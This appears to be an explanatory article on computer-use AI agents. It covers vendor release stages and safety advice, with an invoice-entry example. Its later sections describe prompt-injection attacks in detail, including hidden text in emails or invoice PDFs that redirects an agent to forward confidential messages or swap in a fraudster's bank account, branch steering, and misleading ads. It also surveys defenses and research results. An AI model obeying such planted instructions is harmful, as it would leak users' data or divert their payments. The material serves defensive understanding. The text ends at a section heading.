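# Computer-Use Agents in Live Business Systems: Why Their Makers Urge Caution

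## What is a computer-use agent, and what does "beta" mean?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as an office worker does, by looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The customer describes a task in plain language. The model receives a picture of the screen and replies with the next click or keystroke, repeating this until the task is done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first one, as a public test version, in October 2024, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI followed. Some of these tools are now ordinary commercial products, but *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, still tells customers to isolate the agent from sensitive data and actions, and OpenAI gives similar advice.

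### The agent loop

The model runs on a server, takes in text and images, and outputs text, including structured requests such as a left click at position 512, 742. A separate program, which OpenAI calls the driver, has to carry out these requests. The customer's application supplies this code, which reads the screen or performs an action the customer allows.

The driver first sends the model the task and a screenshot, though sometimes the model's first request is for the screenshot. The model returns an action, with its position given in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The driver performs the action on the real machine and sends back a new screenshot, and the model returns the next action. Anthropic calls this cycle the agent loop. It ends when the model replies in ordinary text without requesting anything further, or when the driver reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

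Anthropic's current tool offers the model 17 actions. Most are basic ones such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations and waiting. A zoom action returns part of the screen at full resolution so that the model can read small print. If the driver shrinks screenshots before sending them, it must also scale the model's coordinates back up, or clicks will land in the wrong place. For work that stays inside web pages, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a browser tool that also reads the page's text and controls.

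A model can also return several actions at once, such as clicking in a field, typing and requesting a screenshot. The driver runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Such a batch can complete a multistep action in one round, so Anthropic advises customers who want human confirmation, a pause in which a person must approve an action, to place it before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends a different format for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a short script that controls the mouse and keyboard and may contain loops and conditions. Anyone approving the agent's work must then judge a small program, which is harder than judging a click.

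Google's Gemini models work in the same loop. Google's *Computer use* explains that the model's reply may also include a safety decision, which marks the suggested action as allowed, needing the user's approval, or blocked. The customer's code still executes the actions.

### Who supplies what

The vendor supplies the model, and the customer usually supplies nearly everything it acts on. After a day with the first version, Willison (2024) summed up the arrangement in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer". The customer picks the machine, signs it in to accounts, and decides which sites it may open and whether any action waits for approval. Anthropic requires the machine to be a sandbox, meaning an isolated machine, container or browser that limits what the agent can reach.

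In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code, customers make these choices on a configuration page. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* describes settings for the machine, stored passwords, an allow list of sites and applications, and a reviewer whom the system emails if it detects suspicious instructions. By default, the agent can operate on any website or application unless the customer turns on access control. If an agent's builder shares it with the default credentials in place, everyone who uses it acts with the builder's access on that machine.

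The agent can work on a machine that doesn't belong to the customer. Microsoft added a hosted browser when it made its tool more widely available, OpenAI runs one too, and firms such as Browserbase and E2B provide others. The company selling the product doesn't always make the model, either. During the preview, Copilot Studio customers could choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In all these arrangements, the customer still controls the accounts and their permissions, but everything visible in a screenshot goes to the model for processing.

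### An accounts-payable agent

Entering invoices is a standard use for these tools. One of Microsoft's sample tasks has the agent open an invoice on one website, copy its details into a form on another and submit the form, with "no confirmation needed". Suppose a manufacturer wants this done every day. Its suppliers post invoices on their own web portals, and its accounts-payable staff, who handle the bills, type them into the company's finance system. An agent might take over the typing like this:

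1. Early in the morning the driver opens a browser on a machine set aside for the purpose and sends the model its task: enter all new invoices from a certain supplier. The first screenshot shows the portal's sign-in page.
2. The agent signs in with a stored password, using an account that the manufacturer opened for it. The next screenshot shows the portal's front page.
3. The model requests a click on the list of invoices and then a filter for the last 24 hours. Two invoices appear, and it requests a click on the first.
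4. The invoice opens as a PDF. The model reads the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank account from the picture, zooming in where the print is small.
5. The model requests a switch to the finance system and returns a batch of clicks and typing that fills in the form. A new screenshot shows the completed entry.
6. The model requests a click on "Submit". The driver can perform it at once or hold it until a clerk approves.

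The finance system is a live system, one that holds real data, so a wrong entry has effects outside any test. If submitting the form releases a payment, the sixth step is also a consequential action, one with real effects that are hard to undo. In the fourth step, the agent reads a PDF written by the supplier or someone posing as the supplier. The PDF reaches the model in the same stream of images as the rest of the job, so it could carry a prompt injection, which is text or an image in outside material that makes the agent follow someone other than its user.

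### Why not connect the systems directly?

For decades, programmers have had a tidier way to connect two programs, the application programming interface, or API. An API is a fixed set of requests that one program can use to get data from another or have it perform actions. If the finance system had one, the manufacturer's software could send it an invoice as a set of fields, and neither a person nor an agent would need to use a mouse.

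Many business systems have no such interface, or none that a customer may use. Microsoft's main argument when it announced its tool was that an agent can work without one: "If a person can use the app, the agent can too." Microsoft's *New and improved computer using agents* also cites vendor portals that change without warning and automations that need constant repair. Its example is Graebel, a firm that handles thousands of employee relocations a year. The requests arrive as free-form emails, and Graebel's own platform had no API support. Its agent now interprets the emails, checks them against business rules, enters the orders through the platform's screens and passes on the exceptions. Microsoft reports less manual effort and faster turnaround but gives no figures. The case is evidence that companies run such agents on live systems, though it reveals little about how often the agents get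 an order wrong.

Companies were automating on-screen work long before computer-use agents. Robotic process automation (RPA) replays steps that a developer has set in advance, such as pressing a button or copying a field. An RPA script breaks when the button moves, and Microsoft presents computer use as the solution because a model can find the button in its new place. But a model is less predictable, because it chooses each action based on what is on the screen, whereas a script for entering invoices repeats the same steps every morning or fails.

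An agent that works through an API also picks its own actions, but only from the requests the developers expose. If they expose a request for creating a draft invoice but none for changing bank details, the agent cannot change bank details through the API. Anthropic set out to remove that kind of restriction. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) contrasts making specific tools for individual tasks with teaching the model "general computer skills". An agent with these skills can request a click on any button visible to its account, so any limits must come from the account, the driver or the machine.

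### What the release labels mean

Software companies release features in stages, and the names vary from firm to firm. Under Google Cloud's definitions, early access is limited to a closed group of invited testers, with no guarantee that the feature will ever be released. A beta or preview is open to more customers for testing, generally without technical support commitments or a service-level agreement (a vendor's promise about how reliably a service will run). Unless Google states otherwise, previews are for test environments only. General availability means that the product is open to all customers and ready for production use, with a service-level agreement where one applies. Google's list doesn't include "research preview", but Microsoft used the phrase for an early trial that customers had to apply to join, which is most similar to Google's early access.

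Calling a service "beta" reduces what Anthropic owes the customer if something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, beta services "may not be suitable for production use" and are provided as is. Anthropic offers no indemnity for them, meaning it does not promise to cover legal claims against the customer, and it caps its liability at $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less. For normal services, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the cap at the past 12 months' fees. A company that had paid $60,000 over the year could recover at most $1,000 for a fault in a beta tool, compared with $60,000 for a fault in a finished one.

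That difference is real, but narrower than the word "production" might suggest. Anthropic also provides its normal services "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. The indemnity for those services covers intellectual property claims, so it would not help the manufacturer whose agent entered a fraudster's bank details.

Microsoft and OpenAI have similar terms. Microsoft offers previews "with all faults", normally outside its service-level agreements, and may not provide customer support for them. It also makes customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build, whether or not previews are involved. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, beta services come without warranty or indemnity. A separate clause on OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and "related agentic features" makes users responsible for what the agents do, for overseeing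 them and for any payments they make. OpenAI does not tie that responsibility to a release stage.

When a product leaves beta, the customer can expect firmer support and perhaps a higher limit on damages, but the same party remains responsible for the agent's actions. None of these definitions requires a tool to meet a set error rate or level of resistance to attack before leaving beta.

### From the first beta to the products of 2026

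Anthropic opened its public beta on October 22, 2024. It called the feature experimental, "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Microsoft's research preview followed in April 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *You can now apply for early stage AI agent computer use* (2025), and the company later widened it to a public preview for customers in the United States. Anthropic's *Release Notes* also describe Claude for Chrome, a browser extension added in August 2025, as experimental. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) came out on October 7.

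Companies began to drop the "preview" and "beta" labels in 2026. Microsoft had told customers during its preview that preview features "aren't meant for production use". On May 13 it made the agents generally available, as Lazrek (2026) announced in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*. Anthropic did the same in *Build production agents with computer use*, on August 19 according to Enterprise DNA (2026), almost 22 months after the first beta. Its Chrome extension followed a week later, according to Anthropic's listing. On September 3 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with computer use as a headline feature, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, noted that the idea was still not a mainstream part of computer work for most people.

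Google released computer use for its Gemini 3.5 Flash model as a public preview in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026).

Knowing the vendor and the date is not always enough to tell whether an agent is in beta. Anthropic's general release covers its newest set of tools, while two earlier versions remain in beta. On Anthropic's own platform, some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, work only with those beta versions. When Microsoft made its announcement in May, its agents were generally available, but the feature for embedding them in multi-step workflows was just entering preview. The manufacturer could therefore be running its invoices through a finished product or a beta, depending on which model and features its developers had picked.

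## What do the vendors advise, and has the advice changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft give customers much the same advice about computer-use agents: run the agent on an isolated machine, limit what it can reach, and have a person approve consequential actions. Most of this advice sets conditions for live use rather than forbidding it. The release labels changed more in 2026 than the advice did. OpenAI changed its advice the most. It at first discouraged customers from trusting the agent in logged-in accounts, and now tells them how to control it there.

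### Three warnings in one sentence

OpenAI published its first guide for developers in 2025, and a copy survives on the note-sharing site HackMD. OpenAI wrote that the model was still in preview and might be susceptible to exploits and mistakes, so "we discourage trusting it in fully authenticated environments or for high-stakes tasks". A fully authenticated environment is one where the agent has signed in to real accounts. The manufacturer's invoice agent would work in two such environments, the supplier's portal and the finance system.

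That sentence combines a release stage, a security risk and a judgment about accuracy. "Preview" describes the product's status, which determines the vendor's obligations to the customer. Exploits are attacks such as prompt injection, and customers can guard against them by restricting what the agent can access. Mistakes happen without any attacker, and how often they happen depends on the model and the task.

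An agent's preview status, its errors and its security vulnerabilities are separate reasons for caution, and one can end while the others remain. A vendor can end a preview with an announcement, but that alone makes the agent neither more accurate nor harder to attack. People often combine all three as "the makers say it isn't ready for production". Google also combined them in September 2026, when it warned users of its Gemini models that "As a Preview capability, Computer Use may contain errors and security vulnerabilities".

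### Limits tied to the preview label

Microsoft's statement that preview features "aren't meant for production use" is probably the most quotable warning from any of the four companies, but it comes from a general notice about preview features, not from advice specific to computer use. The notice also mentioned restricted functionality and the chance to give early feedback. According to Microsoft's release plan, the agents' public preview began on May 27, 2025. The notice stopped applying to them when they became generally available on May 13, 2026.

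Even during the preview, the notice's wording was "aren't meant for", which is weaker than "must not". In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft described the agent at the relocation firm Graebel as already live, so Graebel had presumably built it while the notice still applied.

Google is now the strictest of the four vendors about release stages. Its cloud division normally restricts previews to test environments, and *Computer Use model and tool*, its guide for cloud customers, still described the tool as a preview in June 2026. The guide for the Gemini API, which offers the same models, still described it that way in September. However, a comment in the Gemini guide's sample code advises developers to use a sandbox "in production", so Google evidently expects some of them to use the tool in live systems.

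A model and the computer-use tool it supports can be at different release stages. In September, Google listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a "previous stable model" for computer use while calling the tool a preview. By October, Google had added Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, to the supported list, though it still recommended the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash for this work. The entry for Argon gives no release stage for the tool, so a customer can't conclude from the launch of Gemini 4 that computer use has left preview.

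Google's terms of service also prohibit cloud customers from bypassing its safety system's requests for human approval. On the Gemini API, developers can switch off some of the policies that trigger these requests, such as the one on changing files. Google warns them that requests may still arrive and that their software must handle them.

Anthropic's beta label meant that developers had to add a beta header, a short line that switches on a test feature, to every request. The newest toolset needs no header. OpenAI had also moved beyond a preview by June 2026, when it contrasted its old "Preview integration" with a "GA integration" (general availability) and told developers to keep the old one only for existing software.

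### Security precautions

While its tool was in beta, Anthropic recommended four precautions. In September 2025 Anthropic put them roughly like this:

1. Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) or container with minimal privileges, to prevent attacks on the system and accidents.
2. Avoid giving the model sensitive data, such as login details, to prevent theft.
3. Limit internet access to an allow list of domains, to reduce exposure to malicious content.
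4. Ask a person to confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies, making a financial transaction or agreeing to terms of service.

By November 2026 Anthropic had condensed the security section of its guide. It now gives customers one general instruction, to "isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions", and still requires a sandbox. It still cites prompt injection as the main reason.

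Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that scan screenshots for possible prompt injections. In 2025, when the classifiers flagged a screenshot, they steered the model to ask the user for confirmation. Now they steer it to check whether the instruction really came from the customer, which it can do without asking anyone. Both versions of the guide say that isolation remains important even with the classifiers running. Both also say that customers can have the classifiers turned off, for example where no person is supervising, which implies that Anthropic expects some customers to run the agent unattended.

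Google offers a similar scan, which blocks execution when it finds hidden instructions, but developers have to turn it on. Anthropic and Google customers who keep the default settings therefore start with different protection.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's guide has four rules for customers under the heading "Run safely". The first is to use an isolated browser or virtual machine with an allow list of sites and actions, and to limit access to what the task needs. The second is to treat everything on the screen as untrusted, because text in a page or document cannot grant permission. The third is to have users confirm purchases, data transfers, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. The fourth is to limit a run's steps, time or cost, be able to cancel it, and check the actual outcome, since the model's final answer may be wrong.

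These rules replace the earlier advice against logged-in use. The advice had already changed by June 2026, when OpenAI's guide asked for a person in the loop during "authenticated flows" but let an agent sign in to a site without asking again if the user's original request had explicitly allowed it. The November rules start with a statement that computer use can affect real accounts and data, then set out the controls. OpenAI has become stricter about site access, though. In 2025 it accepted either an allow list or a blocklist, which names only forbidden sites, but since June 2026 it has asked for an allow list. Google still calls a blocklist "a good starting point" and says an allow list is more secure.

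OpenAI's rules count typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it. Read literally, that would cover the invoice agent typing a supplier's bank account number. In June, OpenAI accepted advance approval if the user had explicitly agreed to that specific use of the data, so the manufacturer might not need a clerk to approve each number. But confirming a financial transaction always required approval at the moment of the action.

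Microsoft's preview guide recommended a dedicated machine, a least-privilege account, an allow list of trusted websites and the removal of unnecessary applications. Microsoft dropped the notice about production use at general availability, but in a June 2026 FAQ it still recommended isolated environments, least-privilege accounts and allow lists. It added that customers shouldn't treat its human supervision feature as a fail-safe.

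### Statements about accuracy

Anthropic ends its guide's list of limitations by warning against using Claude for tasks requiring "perfect precision or sensitive user information without human oversight". The agent may therefore do such work if someone oversees it. One example is entering a supplier's bank account number, where one wrong digit can misdirect a payment. Anthropic also tells customers always to review the agent's actions and logs. Because the agent can be slower than a person, Anthropic suggests starting with work where speed isn't critical, such as background research or software testing, in trusted environments.

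In its 2025 tips for writing instructions, Anthropic advised customers to specify "simple, well-defined tasks". By November 2026 it had dropped the word "simple", which is a small sign of growing confidence. Both versions include the warning that Claude may make mistakes in choosing where to click or which tool to use.

OpenAI was blunter in 2025, when it told customers to avoid tasks that were high-stakes or needed high accuracy because some mistakes would be hard to reverse. It cited a score of 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and admitted that the model would not always ask for confirmation when it should. The November 2026 rules make the customer's software responsible for confirming risky actions beforehand and checking the results afterward, but contain no general exclusion of such tasks.

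Google's wording from September 2026 is the most cautious of the current texts. It recommends close supervision for important tasks and advises against using the agent for critical decisions, sensitive data or "actions where serious errors cannot be corrected". In the invoice job, that last restriction would cover making payments, because money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone for good, but not saving drafts, because a clerk can correct a wrong amount the next morning. The bank details could count as sensitive data in either case. Yet Google also presents repetitive data entry and form filling as typical uses, so whether a task fits its advice depends heavily on the data and the form involved.

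Microsoft reports its own success rates, about 80% for web tasks and 35% for desktop applications, and warns that the same task may turn out differently on different runs. To improve results, it mostly recommends writing clearer, more detailed instructions.

### Microsoft's list of unsuitable uses

A month after general availability, Microsoft's answers to frequently asked questions still listed four kinds of work that the tool wasn't meant to do:

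- giving scores or recommendations in sensitive fields, including hiring, healthcare and finance
- carrying out financial transactions
- causing harm, for example by sending spam or spreading misinformation
- passing the organization's data to outsiders without permission

The bans on spam and unauthorized sharing would apply to almost any business software. For a customer with honest intentions, the main restrictions are on scoring and financial transactions.

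Microsoft had already listed the same four exclusions in June 2025, before the product was finished, and warned that the tool "shouldn't be used in high-risk situations" because errors were possible. By June 2026 it had removed that sentence but kept the heading above the list, "Not for sensitive or high-risk use cases". It had also added new cautions, calling computer use "a novel technology with known security risks" and an "early-stage capability" that customers were welcome to experiment with. These descriptions fit poorly with the May announcement, which advertised "enterprise-ready capabilities". Microsoft may not have revised the older text for the release, but customers checking whether the product suited a task would have found it.

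When Microsoft introduced the tool in April 2025, it suggested that finance departments use it to extract data from invoices and enter the data into accounting systems. That use is compatible with the exclusions if entering a bill and paying it are separate steps. In the manufacturer's system, the job fits Microsoft's advice if clicking "Submit" creates an entry that a clerk pays later, but it falls under the exclusion if the click releases the payment. Microsoft makes no exception for payments that a person has approved.

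OpenAI's current rules have users confirm purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's 2025 guide also listed financial transactions among the things a person should confirm. The security section of its current guide no longer lists them, but the guide still allows sensitive tasks under human oversight. Copilot Studio customers could choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the preview, so the advice about payments could differ depending on whether a customer bought access to a Claude model from Anthropic or Microsoft.

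### The advice side by side

| Vendor and date | Status | Isolation | Sensitive data | Confirmation | Excluded or discouraged uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Beta | Dedicated virtual machine or container; minimal privileges; allow list of domains | Avoid giving access, including to login details | A person confirms decisions with real-world consequences | Work where speed is critical |
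| Anthropic, November 2026 | Generally available in the newest toolset; two older versions in beta | Sandbox required | Isolate the agent from it | Human oversight for precise or sensitive tasks | The same tasks without oversight; work where speed is critical |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Beta | Sandboxed browser or container; allow list or blocklist | A person watches the agent on sensitive sites | A person confirms actions with real-world consequences | Fully authenticated environments; high-stakes tasks; tasks needing high accuracy |
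| OpenAI, November 2026 | Generally available by June 2026 | Isolated browser or virtual machine; allow list of sites and actions | Keep credentials out of page text and screenshots | Purchases, data transmission, destructive or hard-to-reverse actions | No general exclusion under "Run safely" |
| Google, September 2026 | Preview | Sandboxed virtual machine, container or limited browser profile | Avoid | Whenever Google's safety system requests it | Critical decisions; sensitive data; serious errors that cannot be corrected |
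| Microsoft, March 2026 | Public preview | Dedicated machine; least privilege; allow lists | Store passwords in encrypted storage or a key vault | A reviewer decides when the system detects suspicious instructions | Production use, under the general preview notice |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Generally available | Trusted, isolated environment; least privilege; allow lists | No unauthorized sharing outside the organization | Reviewers answer the agent's questions, but are no fail-safe | Scoring in sensitive domains; financial transactions; harmful actions |

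### How binding is the advice?

Customers can ignore most of this advice without breaking a contract. In 2025 Anthropic introduced its four precautions with the words "consider taking precautions such as". Google "recommends" supervision, and OpenAI used the word "discourage". In its current rules, OpenAI more firmly tells customers to "apply these controls", but it still describes how to use the agent on real accounts. The clearer obligations include Google's rule against bypassing confirmation requests and Anthropic's ban on using the tool to break the law or violate its usage policy.

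Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all expect agents to work in accounts that hold real data. In September 2025 Anthropic told customers to avoid giving the model login details. But the same guide explained how to supply a username and password if the model needed to log in, and warned that doing so increased the risk from prompt injection. Those instructions were still there in November 2026. Microsoft has built password storage into its product, and Google's sample instructions for an agent list logging in to any account among the steps that need the user's permission.

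The vendors' advice mostly determines how the manufacturer sets up the job. It could give the agent a dedicated machine, an account that can enter invoices but not pay them, and an allow list containing only the supplier's portal and the finance system, and have a clerk approve each submission. That would meet the main conditions Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft now set. If it chose Google, the manufacturer would also have to decide whether suppliers' bank details are sensitive data. Cloud customers would need to check whether the preview terms allow live use.

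## How can content on a screen take control of the agent?

A computer-use agent receives its user's instructions and the contents of the screen as one input, and nothing in that input reliably marks which parts it should obey. Anyone who can put text or an image on the screen may therefore be able to direct the agent, which acts with whatever access its user has given it. Vendors train their models to resist these attacks, called prompt injections, and scan screenshots for them, which makes the attacks less likely to succeed. Designs that prevent outside content from affecting which actions the agent takes give stronger guarantees, but the agents are slower or complete fewer tasks.

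### Why the model confuses documents with orders

A language model breaks its input into small units called tokens and predicts which token should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this creates a security problem. In one example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line are both just earlier tokens, so the model may act on either.

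Databases had a similar weakness. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed command language could read or change the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately. If someone types a command into the surname box, the database searches for a customer with that surname. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C thinks they may never have one. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using.

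Developers label each passage a model receives as coming from the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool such as a web browser, and they train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels work inside the model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as the model processed identical passages with different labels, so that the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied it to a conversation that included some of the model's reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when they were correctly labelled, 83% when they had no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The model was inferring the source of a passage from its style,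 and the label had little effect.

This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Those experiments used text. A screenshot is probably harder to label, because the finance system's buttons and a supplier's PDF can appear in the same picture. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) identifies this mixing as the main obstacle to adapting existing protections to computer use.

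### Why screen control raises the stakes

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Computer-use agents have many sources and sinks.

Any web page, email, document, image or advertisement can contain instructions that take control of the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, looks ordinary to the user but contains white text on a white background telling the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

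The sinks are just as varied. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that mouse and keyboard actions are the most general kind an agent can have because they work on almost any visible interface. Unlike a request to send an email, which includes a recipient, a click specifies only a position. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the same click could sign in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position. A security program that receives only the coordinates cannot determine which of these the click will do.

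The agent also works in accounts where someone has already signed in. The finance system treats the agent's clicks as an authorized user's, so a password does not stop an attacker whose text the agent follows. David C advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For a computer-use agent, that access would include everything its accounts can do through the screen.

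An attacker can succeed even when the agent makes the right decision. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shopkeeper asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The agent correctly chooses that field, but a misleading advertisement on the page causes it to miscalculate the field's position and click the title field instead.

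### A doctored invoice

The manufacturer's invoice agent reads documents from outsiders all day and types bank details into a live system. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents while they run, describes an attack on this kind of agent in which a hidden instruction in an ordinary-looking invoice makes it replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. To deliver the invoice, the attacker could break into the supplier's portal account or pose as a new supplier.

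Along with the usual invoice details, the agent reads a request in the PDF about the supplier's payment details, written in text too faint for a clerk to notice. Entering payment details is part of the agent's job, so the request doesn't stand out as it would in a weather report. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that attackers repeatedly used invoices in this way because the malicious action then resembled a routine next step in processing a document.

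The agent's judgment can fail in several ways:

- It treats the hidden text as an instruction from the manufacturer.
- It recognizes that the text came from the supplier but believes a false statement in it, such as that the finance director has approved a new account.
- It finds no instruction at all, because the attacker has simply printed a different account number on the invoice, and it copies the number correctly.

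False statements and swapped numbers would also fool people, and criminals used them on accounts departments long before agents existed. They are hard to defend against because nothing in the document looks like a command. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult attacks on Claude models through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its default protections on. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor whose email address resembled a colleague's. The stronger Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten.

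The harm depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do. If it can only create drafts, the result is a draft with the wrong bank details, which a clerk may catch. If it can edit supplier records, the false number could divert every later payment to that supplier, including payments for genuine invoices. If it can release payments, the money could be gone the same morning. The attacker could also have the agent copy other suppliers' prices or bank details into a message on the portal.

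To set these limits, David C recommends that a model processing someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier may submit an invoice but may not edit the manufacturer's payment records, so an agent reading the supplier's PDF shouldn't be able to edit them either. OpenAI reasons similarly about a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and uses software to cap refunds.

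### Training the model to resist

Vendors use adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks by training one model to attack its browser agent over long, multistep tasks. When the attacker finds a new type of attack that works, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist it.

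This protection applies to every task and requires no work from the customer. But it only makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, by an amount that has to be measured. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist mostly by recognizing attacks like those in their training, which leaves them exposed to unfamiliar ones. OpenAI reports that as models stopped obeying blunt commands, attackers began using con artists' methods, such as a plausible work email that claims the assistant already has authorization. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

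Training a model to resist injections can also leave it worse at judging what its user has allowed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, which claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model wrongly sent a reply 54% of the time, and SecAlign did so 88% of the time. On similar emails without that claim, the rates were 50% and 85%, so SecAlign was more likely to reply whether or not the emails claimed permission. Its training may have taught it to ignore the typical wording of attacks without teaching it to check what the user wanted. Both models are older than those that vendors now sell for computer use, which may not share the fault.

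### Scanning the screen

Anthropic's scans run automatically, while Google's were still optional in September 2026. After an alarm, Anthropic has the model check where the instruction came from, which leaves the decision to the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Google blocks execution, which is safer if the alarm is real, but a false alarm would interrupt the morning's invoices.

Scanners can find hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and Anthropic says its classifiers look for all three. Scanners have more trouble with plausible lies, and OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks because catching one means detecting misinformation, often without the necessary context.

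Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this on 8,400 emails, written in pairs that were identical except for one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed prior authorization. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test didn't include Anthropic's or Google's scanner, but both would face the same difficulty with the invoice, because a screenshot of the PDF can't show whether the finance director approved the new account.

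Developers can also mark outside content as untrusted before the model reads it, a technique called spotlighting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this a heuristic and cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past it and 11 other recent defenses.

### Keeping outside content from choosing actions

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a different approach in 2023, which divides the job between two models. A planner chooses the actions but is not given outside content, which goes instead to a reader that cannot act.

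Foerster and colleagues adapted this approach to computer use. Their planner writes a complete program before the agent looks at the screen, with branches for the situations it might meet. As the program runs, it queries the reader about details such as whether a login page is showing or where a button is. If the manufacturer's plan contains no step for editing supplier records, nothing in an invoice can add one. This is the closest these agents come to a parameterized query. It gives a firmer guarantee than training or scanning can because no model has to recognize the attack.

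In exchange, the planner has to foresee nearly everything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) explains that an agent can plan the steps for scheduling a meeting in advance if it uses calendar software with known functions, but it cannot know a web page's layout until the page appears. The plans that Foerster and colleagues used averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for an agent with a fixed set of tools. Even with five attempts at each task, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

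Attackers can still influence which branch the program takes. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the part of the system that reads the screen may identify it as one, and the plan's step for dismissing cookie notices will click it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In a related attack on the same system, Choudhary and colleagues misled the part that locates buttons. The plan was to upvote a post, but in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different one.

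Choudhary and colleagues built Secure-CUA, which regains flexibility by planning one action at a time. Software first covers the untrusted parts of the screen. The planner sees the rest and writes a short program for the next action, specifying what to ask about the covered parts and how to use the answers. Only then does an isolated model read the covered content. In simplified form:

action = *f*(trusted content, *g*(untrusted content))

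Here *g* extracts values, such as an account number, and *f* determines where they may go. The planner fixes both before the system reads any outside content, so an invoice can supply the text for the account-number field but cannot change which field the agent fills in. Another model finds that field on the covered screen, where a misleading image cannot affect the search.

On 400 web tasks without attacks, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for the system with complete plans. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Its guarantee depends on handwritten rules that separate trusted from untrusted content, and would fail if those rules missed an attacker's text.

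Secure-CUA doesn't check whether the values it reads are true. If the invoice shows a criminal's account number, the agent will type that number into the correct field. Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, checks values against trusted sources before using them in consequential actions. A component that hasn't seen the new value works out what to expect, and ordinary code then compares the two. For the manufacturer, the system could compare the account number on the invoice with the one already on file and stop if they differ.

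None of the attacks in their tests succeeded against SA-CUA, but it completed only 31% or 39% of 36 ordinary computer tasks, depending on the model, while an unprotected agent completed 58%. Some tasks require acting on information that the agent can't check independently. If a user asks for a laptop with a particular feature, for example, the seller's description may be the only evidence that the laptop has it.

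The manufacturer would face the same problem whenever a supplier really did change banks. An agent that rejects every new account number would hold up that supplier's payments, but one that accepts a convincing explanation could be fooled by a criminal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, without a formal proof, that no fixed rule can avoid both errors, because an attacker can always invent circumstances in which the harmful action would be appropriate. To tell a real change from a fraud, the agent or a clerk needs evidence from a source the invoice's sender doesn't control.

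## How often do these attacks succeed, and is the problem solved?

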